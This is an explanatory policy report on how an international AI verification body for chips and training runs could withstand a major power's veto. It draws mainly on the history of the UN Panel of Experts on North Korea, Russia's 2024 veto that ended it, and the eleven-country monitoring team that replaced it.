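# How international AI verification bodies could survive a veto by a major power

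## What an AI verification body would do, and how a major power could stop it

An international AI verification body would check whether states and companies follow agreed rules on advanced AI. Many proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes versions that would monitor advanced AI chips and verify that they are used safely, much as the IAEA monitors uranium.

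Chips are a natural place to start, because a company needs many thousands of them to build a leading model, and they sit in large data centres that draw a lot of power. Inspectors would want to know how many chips a state has, where they are, who controls them and what ran on them. A training run, in which many chips work together for weeks or months to produce a model, might have to be declared if it is above a certain size, and inspectors would look for undeclared runs. They would also want to know whether the developer carried out the safety tests it reported, and whether it tested the same model that it released. These checks need different kinds of evidence, and some are much harder than others to do from a distance.

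The argument for such a body is that states will not hold back if they suspect their rivals are cheating. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later became chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed confining research on superintelligence to one secure international laboratory. Wasil points out that a ban on such work everywhere else would mean little unless the signatories could detect a secret project. In September 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

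As of December 2026, no international body has the power to enter a data centre or demand access to a model. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists elements including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but no right of entry for inspectors. The UN has a scientific panel on AI that supplies evidence and a dialogue among governments for discussion, but neither carries out inspections. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and AFP, whose report the Tribune printed,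 judged international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

### Monitoring, judging and enforcing

Monitoring, judging compliance and enforcement are separate jobs that people often conflate. Monitoring means collecting facts, such as chip counts, sensor readings, documents and interviews. Judging compliance means comparing those facts with a rule and stating whether someone broke it. Enforcement means penalizing a breach, for instance through economic sanctions.

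The IAEA does the first two. It has no power to punish, and it reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which does similar work, can suspend a member's privileges, but it also refers the most serious cases to the Council. Wasil concludes that verification can work reasonably well while enforcement still depends on what the most powerful states want.

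The damage a veto can do depends on who created the monitoring body. The IAEA and the OPCW draw their authority from treaties, so if a permanent member of the Security Council vetoes punishment of an ally, the inspectorate still exists and can still publish its findings. By contrast, the Council itself creates the small panels of experts that investigate breaches of UN sanctions, and it decides how long they last. A veto can therefore remove the monitor along with the punishment. The designers of an AI verification body would have to choose between these two sources of authority or find another.

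### How one vote stops the Security Council

The Security Council has fifteen members, of which five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten serve two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations reproduces in *Voting System*, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member's vote against is called a veto, and it defeats a draft even if the other fourteen members support it. Permanent members can abstain without blocking a draft that has nine votes in favour. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members and cannot be vetoed.

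The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions, which fall under a different chapter. A permanent member can therefore veto measures responding to its own conduct, as Russia did in February 2022 with a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. An AI monitor that caught a permanent member breaking the rules would have to send its findings to a Council where that member has a veto.

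The founders accepted this knowingly. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had faltered without American participation, and the major powers would not join a new organisation that could commit them against their will. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings and are not officially attributed to any country. Vetoes have become more frequent, with 47 in the ten years from 2015 to 2024, against 36 in the twenty-five years before that. These figures leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain.

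The veto rule is unlikely to change. A Charter amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, so each of the five would have to agree to give up its own veto power. Designers of an AI verification body should therefore assume that the veto will remain.

### Mandates that run out

Most sanctions panels work under a mandate, a legal text that sets out what they may do and for how long, and the Council normally decides once a year whether to extend it. Creating a panel and renewing one are both substantive decisions, as Kapoor (2024) explains in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, so a permanent member may veto either.

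When a mandate expires by default, the panel's supporters need nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members every year, and one failed renewal closes the panel. If, for illustration, the chance of a veto at each renewal were 5 per cent, the chance of the panel surviving fourteen renewals would be 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 per cent. If the Council had set up the panel with no end date, closing it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member that valued the panel could veto.

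Even with a secure mandate, a panel is fairly weak. Its members are consultants, not UN staff, usually on one-year contracts, and they work under the direction of a sanctions committee. They cannot compel testimony or documents. In 2016 the panel on North Korea reported that about 40 per cent of its requests to UN member states remained unanswered. Panels rely on cooperative governments and public sources for information, which is why, in Kapoor's account, diplomacy is such a large part of the job.

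The committee above the panel has a stricter voting rule than the Council itself: all fifteen Council members sit on it, and it decides by consensus. Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) notes that every member, elected or permanent, can therefore stop a decision. Blocking consensus differs from a veto in the strict sense, both in who can do it and in what it can stop. A state cannot end the panel's mandate by blocking consensus in a committee, but it can keep a smuggler's name off the sanctions list, for example, because the panel only recommends names and the committee or the Council decides.

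A member can block a proposal quietly. Under a common procedure, the committee's chair circulates a proposal in writing, and it passes if nobody objects within five working days. A member that does not want to object openly can instead place a "hold", which is a request for more time. In the North Korea committee, a hold could normally last up to six months, with a possible extension of three months, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*. The rules that the UN Security Council (2023) published for its Haiti committee let the chair refer a deadlocked matter to the full Council. The Council can then pass the proposal over an elected member's objection, but a permanent member can veto it.

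### What the General Assembly can add

Since 2022, a veto has had one automatic consequence, a debate in the UN General Assembly. Under the *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), the Assembly's president must convene the debate within ten working days, unless an emergency special session on the same situation is already under way. The state that cast the veto gets priority on the speakers' list. The resolution also invites, but does not oblige, the Security Council to send a special report beforehand.

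The Assembly adopted the rule without a vote. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 co-sponsors. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution*, Russia's delegate objected that permanent members already explain their vetoes in the Council and that the debate would only put pressure on the Council. Sweden, speaking for the Nordic countries, welcomed the pressure because the aim was to discourage vetoes.

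Up to the end of 2025, every permanent member that cast a veto chose to speak in the debate that followed, although the rule requiring these debates does not require them to speak. But there is little sign that the debates deter vetoes. In 2024, the second full year under the rule, permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most since 1986. More wars and worse relations among the powers probably explain much of that, and nobody can say how many vetoes there would have been without the debates.

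The debate also cannot reverse the veto, extend a mandate or oblige a government to admit inspectors. Assembly resolutions carry moral and political weight but generally do not bind states, as UN News noted in *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024). On 11 April 2024 the Assembly discussed Russia's veto of the North Korea panel's renewal, but the panel still closed at the end of the month.

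### Obstruction, capture and termination

A veto is the most visible way to stop a monitor, but a hostile state also has less visible ways, and a rule that guards against one may do nothing about the others.

Obstruction slows or weakens a body that still exists, by holding up appointments, money, evidence or publication. In 2026, for example, Security Council members could not agree on who should chair the sanctions committees. Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods* describes the committees as still functioning only at a minimal level in August. No one had cast a veto, and the committees kept their full legal powers.

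A verification body is captured when a state or company gains enough control over its staff, funds or information to make its work serve that state's or company's interests. A captured body may still appear to function normally. During the 1990s, American intelligence services used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, which gave Iraq a real grievance to raise against the inspectors' findings. For an AI monitor, the risk could come from companies as well as governments, since a few firms hold much of the expertise and nearly all of the data.

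Termination means ending a body's legal authority to work. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions on Mali, which also ended the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored them.

### A hostile vote and refusal of access

All three threats act on the institution itself. A state can also stop monitoring through refusal of access, which means keeping inspectors, sensors or data requests out of its territory regardless of any vote. Remedies for a veto do little against refusal, and vice versa, because a veto removes the body's authority while refusal deprives it of evidence.

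The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea relied on other governments and public sources because North Korea was never a willing host. Ships carrying banned coal or oil sail through waters where others can photograph them, and money moves through foreign banks. When Russia used its veto to end the panel in 2024, the UN lost its authority to do this work, but other states could still watch the ships and banks, and a group of them soon set up their own team.

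An AI monitor would be able to see much less from outside. Satellites can find a large data centre and give some idea of its power supply, but they cannot show which model its chips are training or whether the operator tested that model as it claimed. To check those things, inspectors need to be let in, allowed to install equipment, or given records they can check. If the data centre is in Texas or Inner Mongolia, whoever provides that access answers to the US or Chinese government.

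States can promise access in advance. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept "challenge inspections", which the OPCW can launch at as little as twelve hours' notice, according to Wasil. Such a promise makes refusal itself a breach, which other states can see and respond to. But a major power can still keep inspectors out, or withdraw from the agreement altogether, as the United States did in 2018 with the nuclear deal that had brought extensive IAEA inspections to Iran.

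The Security Council veto and control over access to data centres also belong to different sets of states. Russia could use its veto to end an AI panel that the Council had created. It has only a small share of the world's advanced chips, so it would have little to hide from the panel. A Gulf state with large data centres has no veto but full control over who enters them. The United States and China have both powers. Creating the monitor outside the Council would avoid Russia's veto, but the United States and China could still refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Each would probably admit inspectors only if the other did.

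## The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, 2009–2024

The Security Council renewed the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea unanimously every year until Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, ending the panel's fifteen years of work. The panel had already been losing its ability to report for some time, mainly because of the rules on who could sit on it and who had to agree before it published.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and a committee of all fifteen Council members oversaw them. After a second test in May 2009, the Council's *Resolution 1874* (2009) asked the Secretary-General to create a group of up to seven experts for an initial year, "acting under the direction of the Committee". The experts would collect and analyse information about breaches and recommend ways to make the sanctions work better. In 2013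 the Council added an eighth expert, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *UN Security Council Resolution 2094 on North Korea*.

The panel normally wrote two reports a year, a midterm and a final one, and the committee discussed each before it went to the Council. Before naming a person, company or state, the panel offered them a right of reply. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024), in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, an International Crisis Group analysis, count twenty reports, the last of them 615 pages long.

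The experts had to be independent of their governments. But the panel always included a national of each of the five permanent members, plus one from Japan and one from South Korea, which Green and colleagues describe as unusual for a sanctions panel. Diplomats long suspected that some experts took instructions from their governments.

The panel's mandate ran for a year at a time, while the sanctions had no end date. That difference shaped the negotiations in 2024.

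### How findings disappeared before publication

A finding had to get past the other experts, the committee, and then the procedure for releasing the report. States or their nationals stopped findings at each stage at some point.

At first, China obstructed the release of the panel's reports. In 2010 it held up a 75-page report for six months, according to a newspaper story that Arms Control Wonk (2010) reproduced. The report alleged that North Korea might have passed missile and nuclear technology to Syria, Iran and Burma. The next year China told Council members that it would block a special report on North Korea's nuclear breaches. Charbonneau wrote in *China blocks U.N. report on N.Korea nuclear breaches* that diplomats found this odd because one of the experts behind the report, Xiaodong Xue, was Chinese. At that stage, a Chinese expert could evidently put his name to a report that his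 government did not want published.

In 2018 the dispute moved to the committee. The panel's draft midterm report described sanctions violations by Russian actors, Russia objected, and the panel accepted some of its amendments. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* (2018), the United States then used a two-day objection period to stop the amended report from going to the wider UN membership, and its ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused the panel of yielding to pressure and demanded the original text. At a Council meeting on 17 September, her Russian counterpart, Vassily Nebenzia, answered that Russia had merely "insisted on having our position reflected in the document" (Euronews, 2018). Most governments officially received neither version.

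The fullest account of obstruction inside the panel is *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024). Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who coordinated the panel from May 2021 to April 2023, wrote it shortly after the veto for 38 North, a Washington-based programme that follows North Korea. The panel could publish only what every expert agreed to. By his account, most experts set national interests aside, but the Russian and Chinese experts used this rule to keep whole investigations out of the reports and to remove or weaken analysis that Moscow and Beijing disliked. The UN Secretariat employed all the experts under contracts that required impartiality but did nothing to enforce that requirement.

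The consensus rule also reduced the evidence available to the panel. Many investigations started from intelligence that governments had stripped of sensitive detail before sharing, which the panel then tried to corroborate. When Russian and Chinese experts kept the best of this material out of the panel's published reports, governments became less willing to share it. A state deciding whether to tell an AI verification body about an undeclared data centre would make the same calculation, since disclosure puts the source at risk and brings no benefit if a rival's expert can block publication of the finding.

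Penton-Voak lost his post in the dispute, so he is not a neutral witness, but other evidence supports his account. Smith's *Russian veto points to ‘grim future’ for North Korea sanctions enforcement* reports that a former senior member told Reuters the panel's last report barely mentioned China, North Korea's largest trading partner. Two panel members also questioned whether the panel had the authority to write separate reports on missile launches. Japan tried to settle the point during the 2023 mandate renewal, but China and Russia opposed the wording, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2023).

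In 2021 the Chinese expert added a series of dissenting footnotes to a report, so readers could see both the finding and the objection. Green and colleagues call this highly unusual. If this had been the normal procedure, one expert could have disputed a finding without being able to delete it.

The committee did very little with the findings that did reach it. Penton-Voak wrote that it continued to approve humanitarian exemptions efficiently, but after 2017 took no concrete action on any panel recommendation about implementing the sanctions. Russia and China could each block the committee's decisions, and from 2019 at the latest they showed no interest in enforcing the sanctions.

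### Blocked appointments and the Mali veto

A state that objects to a panel's work can also block the appointment of its members. In 2021 Russia held up the appointment of experts to the panels on South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali. The terms of the first three groups had expired between 1 July and 31 August, and Mali's was due to end on 30 September, according to *Flouting UN sanctions in Africa?*, a Reuters story in The Business Standard. Investigations in the first three countries were already running late.

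Russia argued that the proposed experts were not geographically balanced and that some were not impartial, according to diplomats cited in AP's *UN diplomats* (2021). Diplomats also said Russia wanted more Russians on the panels. The complaint about balance had some basis, since many of the experts came from Western countries. But Russia had another reason to dislike these investigations. Earlier that year, RFE/RL reported, UN monitors of the Central African Republic sanctions had condemned grave abuses attributed to the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company.

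In the March 2023 negotiations over the North Korea panel, Russia proposed that the Secretariat obtain the committee's consent before appointing experts or their coordinator, rather than merely consult it as the existing text required. This would have let any committee member block an appointment. The United States, Britain, France and Ecuador opposed the change, and the Council renewed the panel without it. The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9292nd meeting* (2023) shows that all fifteen members voted in favour, and that China and Russia afterwards expressed regret that the text left out their proposals on how the panel worked.

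Within weeks China got something similar in practice. It insisted that the panel could not continue unless its British coordinator, Penton-Voak, was replaced, according to USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* (2024). A last-minute compromise kept the panel working but required him to step down, sources told NK News. That August he said that two colleagues were "misusing the principle of consensus" and that the next report would be fundamentally diluted, in remarks carried by Daum's *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*.

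The same month, Russia closed the panel on Mali. The Council had created the Mali sanctions in 2017, at the Malian government's request, to press armed groups to carry out a 2015 peace agreement. Mali's transitional authorities revoked the experts' visas in June 2022, so the panel spent its last year reporting from outside the country. Even so, its August 2023 report described sexual violence, including rape, by Malian forces and by foreign personnel who were presumably from Wagner. The panel suggested the violence was systematic, according to Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023). Mali called the panel biased and asked the Council to end the sanctions.

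France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing both the sanctions and the panel. Russia vetoed their draft on 30 August, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia then proposed its own draft, which would have kept the sanctions for a final year and dissolved the panel at once. Only Russia voted for it, Japan voted against, and the other thirteen members abstained (United Nations, *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council’s Failure*, 2023). Both drafts failed, so the sanctions and the panel lapsed.

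Russia argued that a panel forced on an unwilling government could not help a peace process, and that sanctions requested by Mali made little sense once Mali no longer wanted them. The Council's three African members disagreed and voted to keep both. Russia's own draft also fits poorly with its argument, because it would have kept the sanctions for another year and removed only the investigators who had been reporting on Wagner. Russia presented this as a compromise, but the American delegate said its purpose was to stop the publication of uncomfortable truths about Wagner.

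### The negotiations of March 2024

The United States, which drafted the Council's texts on North Korea, circulated a first draft of the resolution renewing the panel on 26 February 2024. Three rounds of talks followed. China and Russia objected twice, on 18 and 21 March, during a "silence" period, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. The United States scheduled a vote for 22 March and then postponed it to allow more time.

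China wanted to drop the midterm report and to require the committee to endorse the panel's reports before they reached the Council, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). The endorsement requirement would have let any committee member block a report.

Russia asked for a sunset clause that would make the Council renew the sanctions themselves every year. The sanctions had no end date, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them. The clause would have let Russia end them by vetoing a renewal. The United States refused to put the whole sanctions regime at risk in 2025 in return for one more year of the panel. Malta's delegate argued that the Council should keep the panel's renewal separate from any debate about the sanctions.

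The final draft contained several concessions. The midterm report would become confidential, with only an oral briefing for other UN members. The committee would report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, as China had asked. The Council would also say it was prepared to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025, although a review is much weaker than an expiry date. According to Green and colleagues, the United States, Japan and South Korea hoped that the concession on publication would lead China to restrain Russia, or at least to vote for the draft. Chinese diplomats said they lacked the leverage to prevent a veto.

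On 28 March the draft received thirteen votes in favour. Russia voted against and China abstained. In April Russia suggested it might propose its own text, but found little support and dropped the idea. The experts made a last visit to Kyiv that month and stopped work on 30 April, when their mandate expired.

### Russia's reasons and its arms purchases

Russia's best argument was that the sanctions had no end date. Resolution 1874 committed the Council to keep them under review and to consider modifying, suspending or lifting them as North Korea complied. But any change required a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. China and Russia had tried and failed to ease the sanctions on humanitarian grounds. A government that had voted for the measures in 2006 or 2017 could not later withdraw its support except by ceasing to enforce them or by vetoing the renewal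 of the panel, whose mandate, unlike the sanctions, had an end date.

Russia also said that the sanctions had failed. Its delegate told the Council that they had neither achieved their stated aims nor encouraged dialogue, and that they placed a heavy burden on North Korea's population, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024). North Korea tested more than thirty ballistic missiles in 2023 alone, and the panel itself had recommended in 2022 that the committee consider exempting some exports to pay for humanitarian supplies. South Korean officials reply that the sanctions slowed the weapons programmes and bought time for defence. Davenport's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (2024) notes that the panel found in its final report that North Korea had become more self-sufficient in missile production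 but still needed illicit imports for some materials, a finding both sides can cite. If the sanctions had failed, that would be a reason to change them, but not obviously a reason to stop recording who broke them.

Russia accused the panel itself of bias. Nebenzia said it reprinted biased information and analysed newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs, all to the benefit of the West. The complaint had some basis, because nationals of the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea held at least five of the eight seats.

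Penton-Voak conceded that the panel relied on Western information, but said that it corroborated the material before using it and that Russia and China never provided information or analysis of their own, despite repeated requests. The consensus rule strengthens his case, since the panel could publish nothing without the Russian expert's agreement. Still, relying on Western leads could have skewed which cases the panel found, even if every case it published was accurate. Russia and China could have corrected that imbalance by supplying leads of their own.

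Russia's critics said it used the veto to hide its own conduct. UN sanctions forbid North Korea to export arms, and Russia was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) cites American and South Korean official figures of more than 10,000 containers of equipment and munitions delivered, possibly including over three million rounds. The panel had begun to report on this trade. In the *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by Japan's Mission to the UN, five governments called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea "and by Russia itself". South Korea's delegate compared it to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Russia and North Korea denied any arms deals, and Russia said NATO countries wanted to use the panel to spread unfounded insinuations.

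The timing supports the critics. The sanctions were just as open-ended and the panel's membership just as lopsided in March 2022 and March 2023, when Russia voted to renew the panel's mandate. But by 2024, Russia was buying North Korean weapons and appearing in the panel's reports. The Mali draft of 2023 also shows that Russia was willing to keep sanctions if it could get rid of the investigators.

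However, Russia did offer to keep the North Korea panel in exchange for the sunset clause, and the experts could have continued reporting for another year if the United States had agreed. Green and colleagues judge that the offer appeared designed to fail. Nobody tested it, so Russia may have wanted leverage over the sanctions as much as an end to the reports.

### What outlasted the panel

The veto did not affect the sanctions, which had no expiry date and remained legally binding on every UN member, including Russia, after 30 April. In Mali's case, the sanctions and the panel had both needed renewal, so one vote ended both.

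The committee also survived and kept its authority to gather evidence. In theory, its chair could have taken over some of the panel's investigative work by asking governments, researchers and UN agencies for information. But Green and colleagues point out that Russia or China could block even an invitation to a briefer. Council members could still raise breaches at Council meetings, where the committee's consensus rule does not apply.

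The panel's reports listed companies, ships and individuals, along with bank accounts and contact details. Banks, insurers and corporate due-diligence departments used this information to act against sanctions evaders, according to 38 North. Hugh Griffiths, another former head of the panel, told Reuters that banks and insurers had come to rely on independent reports when freezing and closing accounts tied to North Korea's networks abroad. Both men had an interest in showing that their work mattered, and neither said how many accounts were closed. Their claim is still plausible, because a bank can drop a customer without a Council resolution. The lenders, insurers and chip suppliers that data-centre operators depend on might use an AI monitor's findings in a similar way, provided the monitor could publish equally specific details.

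Governments also used the reports. Penton-Voak thought the reports added little for states with their own intelligence on North Korea, but for most UN members they were the only way to understand their detailed obligations, and many improved their customs and export controls as a result.

UN status had also largely protected the experts from lawyers acting for the companies they named. Penton-Voak warned that a replacement outside the UN would need expensive legal support, and that no state or company would be obliged to help it. He still favoured one, because governments that did not want the sanctions enforced would no longer be able to suppress findings. In RUSI's *US calls for China to help monitor sanctions on North Korea* (2024), former panel member Aaron Arnold said he expected banks to use such a body's reports even if they lacked the political legitimacy of a UN mandate. In October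 2024 the United States, Japan and South Korea announced a monitoring team outside the UN.

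## The eleven-country team that replaced the North Korea panel

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) took over the work of the UN panel, which closed on 30 April 2024, and issued its first report thirteen months after the closure. It is a plurilateral body, meaning that a limited number of states set it up without seeking universal membership. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand announced it in Seoul on 16 October 2024. Its goal, according to the FCDO's *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024), is to help enforce the existing UN sanctions by publishing information about breaches. The statement set no end date, so the team needs no yearly renewal and no Security Council vote can close it.

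South Korea, the United States and Japan considered creating the team under the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and where it would have had more authority, according to Seo (2024), in *New multinational body launched to monitor North Korea sanctions*. They dropped the idea because it would have taken too long and the Assembly might have had to extend the mandate every year. They did not consult China or Russia.

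A steering committee of the member states first met in Washington on 19 February 2025. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026) lists the meeting directly after a January 2026 briefing, which suggests it took place in 2026, but Global Affairs Canada's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Steering Committee inaugural meeting joint statement* (2025) is dated 20 February 2025, which confirms the earlier year. The team consists of government officials (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Its members urged other countries to join, but none had done so by October 2026.

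### What the team reported

The team's first report, MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), came out on 29 May 2025 and examined the arms trade that the UN panel had begun to investigate. The team reported that North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions since September 2023, at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, and over 11,000 troops. It said Russia had supplied air-defence equipment in return, and far more oil than the UN cap allows. The report lists the tail numbers of six aircraft and the registration numbers of four ships.

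It credited most of these findings to "an MSMT participating state", so a reader cannot tell which government supplied a figure or how that government knew. Some of the findings have outside support. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined missile remains in Ukraine and found Korean characters on the parts and a mark that may mean the missile was made in 2024. Russia and North Korea acknowledged the troop deployment in April 2025.

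The ammunition figure is less certain. One member state counted as many as 9 million rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit that works from public data, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over the twenty months to March 2025, though it counted fewer types of ammunition. The team published both numbers without reconciling them. By March 2026 the Centre had put the total since mid-2023 at 8 to 11 million, according to Security Council Report, so 9 million in a single year still looks high.

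MSMT's second report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), came out on 22 October 2025 and covered hacking and the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The team estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. It found IT workers in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 in China, and reported that North Korea had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks. Six companies contributed directly, among them the blockchain analysts Chainalysis and the freelance marketplace Upwork, which hold records that satellites cannot collect.

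38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* ranks the team's report among the most detailed accounts of North Korea's IT workers, but finds that it lists laundering techniques without showing how they fit together. Governments with few analysts would struggle to work out where to intervene.

On 16 September 2026 the MSMT published its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*. UN resolutions required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The team estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they had earned North Korea $450 million to $800 million in 2025. China had 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, leaving only about 600 to 1,300 elsewhere. Some of those in Russia were building military drones, and the Russian government had created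 a visa scheme to disguise workers as students.

Before publishing, the team notified 35 countries that it had identified North Korean workers in their territory and gave them a chance to respond. It published replies that contained new and substantive information. This resembles the UN panel's right of reply, and it makes errors easier to catch. Advance notice also gives a government time to hide evidence. That matters little when the evidence is a workforce of thousands, but it would matter more for an AI monitor whose evidence was a log file on a data-centre server.

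The second and third reports both express "high confidence" in their assertions, but on different grounds. In 2025 the team wrote that it had corroborated the content against multiple sources. In 2026 it acknowledged that it could not verify everything in the media reports it cited, and wrote that the content "corroborates the MSMT’s understanding" of the labour programme. The 2026 basis is weaker, because evidence that fits what the members already believed is less convincing than evidence from several independent sources. The team can also be confident that the programme exists without knowing its size precisely, and the upper estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lower one.

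### What governments did with the findings

The third report includes an annex on actions that followed from the team's earlier work. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) summarises the steps four countries had taken by July 2026. Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation into a woman suspected of laundering IT workers' pay. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents. Laos confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans named in the 2025 report had entered the country and said all had left by 2025, but denied that several of the listed companies existed. The United States sanctioned people and companies in Laos and Vietnam in March 2026.

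None of these four countries belongs to the team, so their cooperation is better than some observers expected. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, written soon after the first steering meeting, predicted that neutral governments would tend to ignore the team's requests and that multinational companies afraid of losing access to Western banks would be most receptive. American pressure may explain some of the cooperation. China and Russia, which host nearly all the workers, are not among the four.

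A round of sanctions followed in October 2026. On the 12th the EU listed three people and four entities (The Brussels Times, *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*, 2026). They included Samolet Group, a Russian property developer, for employing North Koreans on building sites in Vladivostok, and a North Korean missile researcher whom Pyongyang had sent to Russia as a technician. *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (Reddy, 2026) reported that these seven were part of a package of 1,569 listings, most of them aimed at Russia's arms industry. Ten European states outside the EU later aligned with the North Korea listings. Australia named two North Koreans and two North Korean entities on 23 October, and the United States also imposed sanctions that month.

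The eleven members and the EU wrote in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026) that these measures "build on detailed reporting" by the team. The claim is hard to test, and the link between the reporting and the sanctions varies from case to case. The EU listed Samolet less than four weeks after the team's report on overseas labour, although it could have built the case from its own information. Australia did not need the team to find its two targets. Both were already wanted in the United States, and the US Treasury had described one as a key figure in sanctions evasion in 2024, according to the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik's *Australia objęła sankcjami osoby i podmioty z Korei Płn* (2026).

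### How the team compares with the panel

| | UN panel, 2009–2024 | Eleven-country team |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Security Council resolution, renewed yearly | Joint statement by governments, no end date |
| Authors | Up to eight experts, formally independent | Officials of the member governments |
| China and Russia | One expert each | Not members |
| Output | Normally two broad reports a year | Three single-topic reports in 23 months |
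| Main evidence | Government leads, replies from states, open sources | Members' own information, open sources, some company data |

The team has reported less often than its founders promised. South Korea's foreign ministry said in 2024 that the team would report more often than the panel, which would have produced about four reports in the same 23 months. The team's third report came eleven months after its second. Each report covers only one subject, and none has yet been about North Korea's coal exports.

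The team has been much more candid than the panel, naming Chinese banks and accusing the Russian state of running a visa fraud. 38 North had worried that members would soften their findings to protect trade with China or, in Washington's case, peace talks with Russia. The published reports give little sign of this, though outsiders cannot see what the members left out. The penalties have been more selective than the reports. The EU and Australian listings of October 2026 included Russian and North Korean targets but no Chinese bank.

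The team probably also has better access to intelligence than the panel did, because its members can supply satellite images of North Korean ports knowing that no hostile state has a say over publication.

The choice of members brings drawbacks as well as these advantages. The team has no one to perform what 38 North calls the "challenge function" that Russian and Chinese experts provided on the panel. Findings that survived their objections were harder to dismiss.

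The team also rarely needs to investigate its own members. Its 2025 report described people in Japan and the United States who had helped North Korean IT workers, but they were private individuals, and the report accused neither government of breaking the sanctions. A similar AI monitor led by the United States would have to report on American companies, and perhaps on the American government, from the start.

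### The objections and the replies

North Korea rejects the team outright. After the third report's findings on North Korean labor abroad, its foreign ministry called the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). It also accused the team of fabricating the report to make normal economic cooperation look illegal (Daily Maverick, 2026, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*). The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since the second defends the work abroad more than it denies it. The Security Council banned that work in 2017, with China and Russia voting in favor.

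A more serious objection concerns legitimacy. Aaron Arnold, the former panel member, said in VOA's *New body to monitor North Korea sanctions enforcement faces doubts about legitimacy* that some states would not trust a team without a UN mandate, probably including those most exposed to North Korean sanctions evasion. Security Council Report said some Council members share this doubt, and suggested that the team admit more members and explain more about how it operates.

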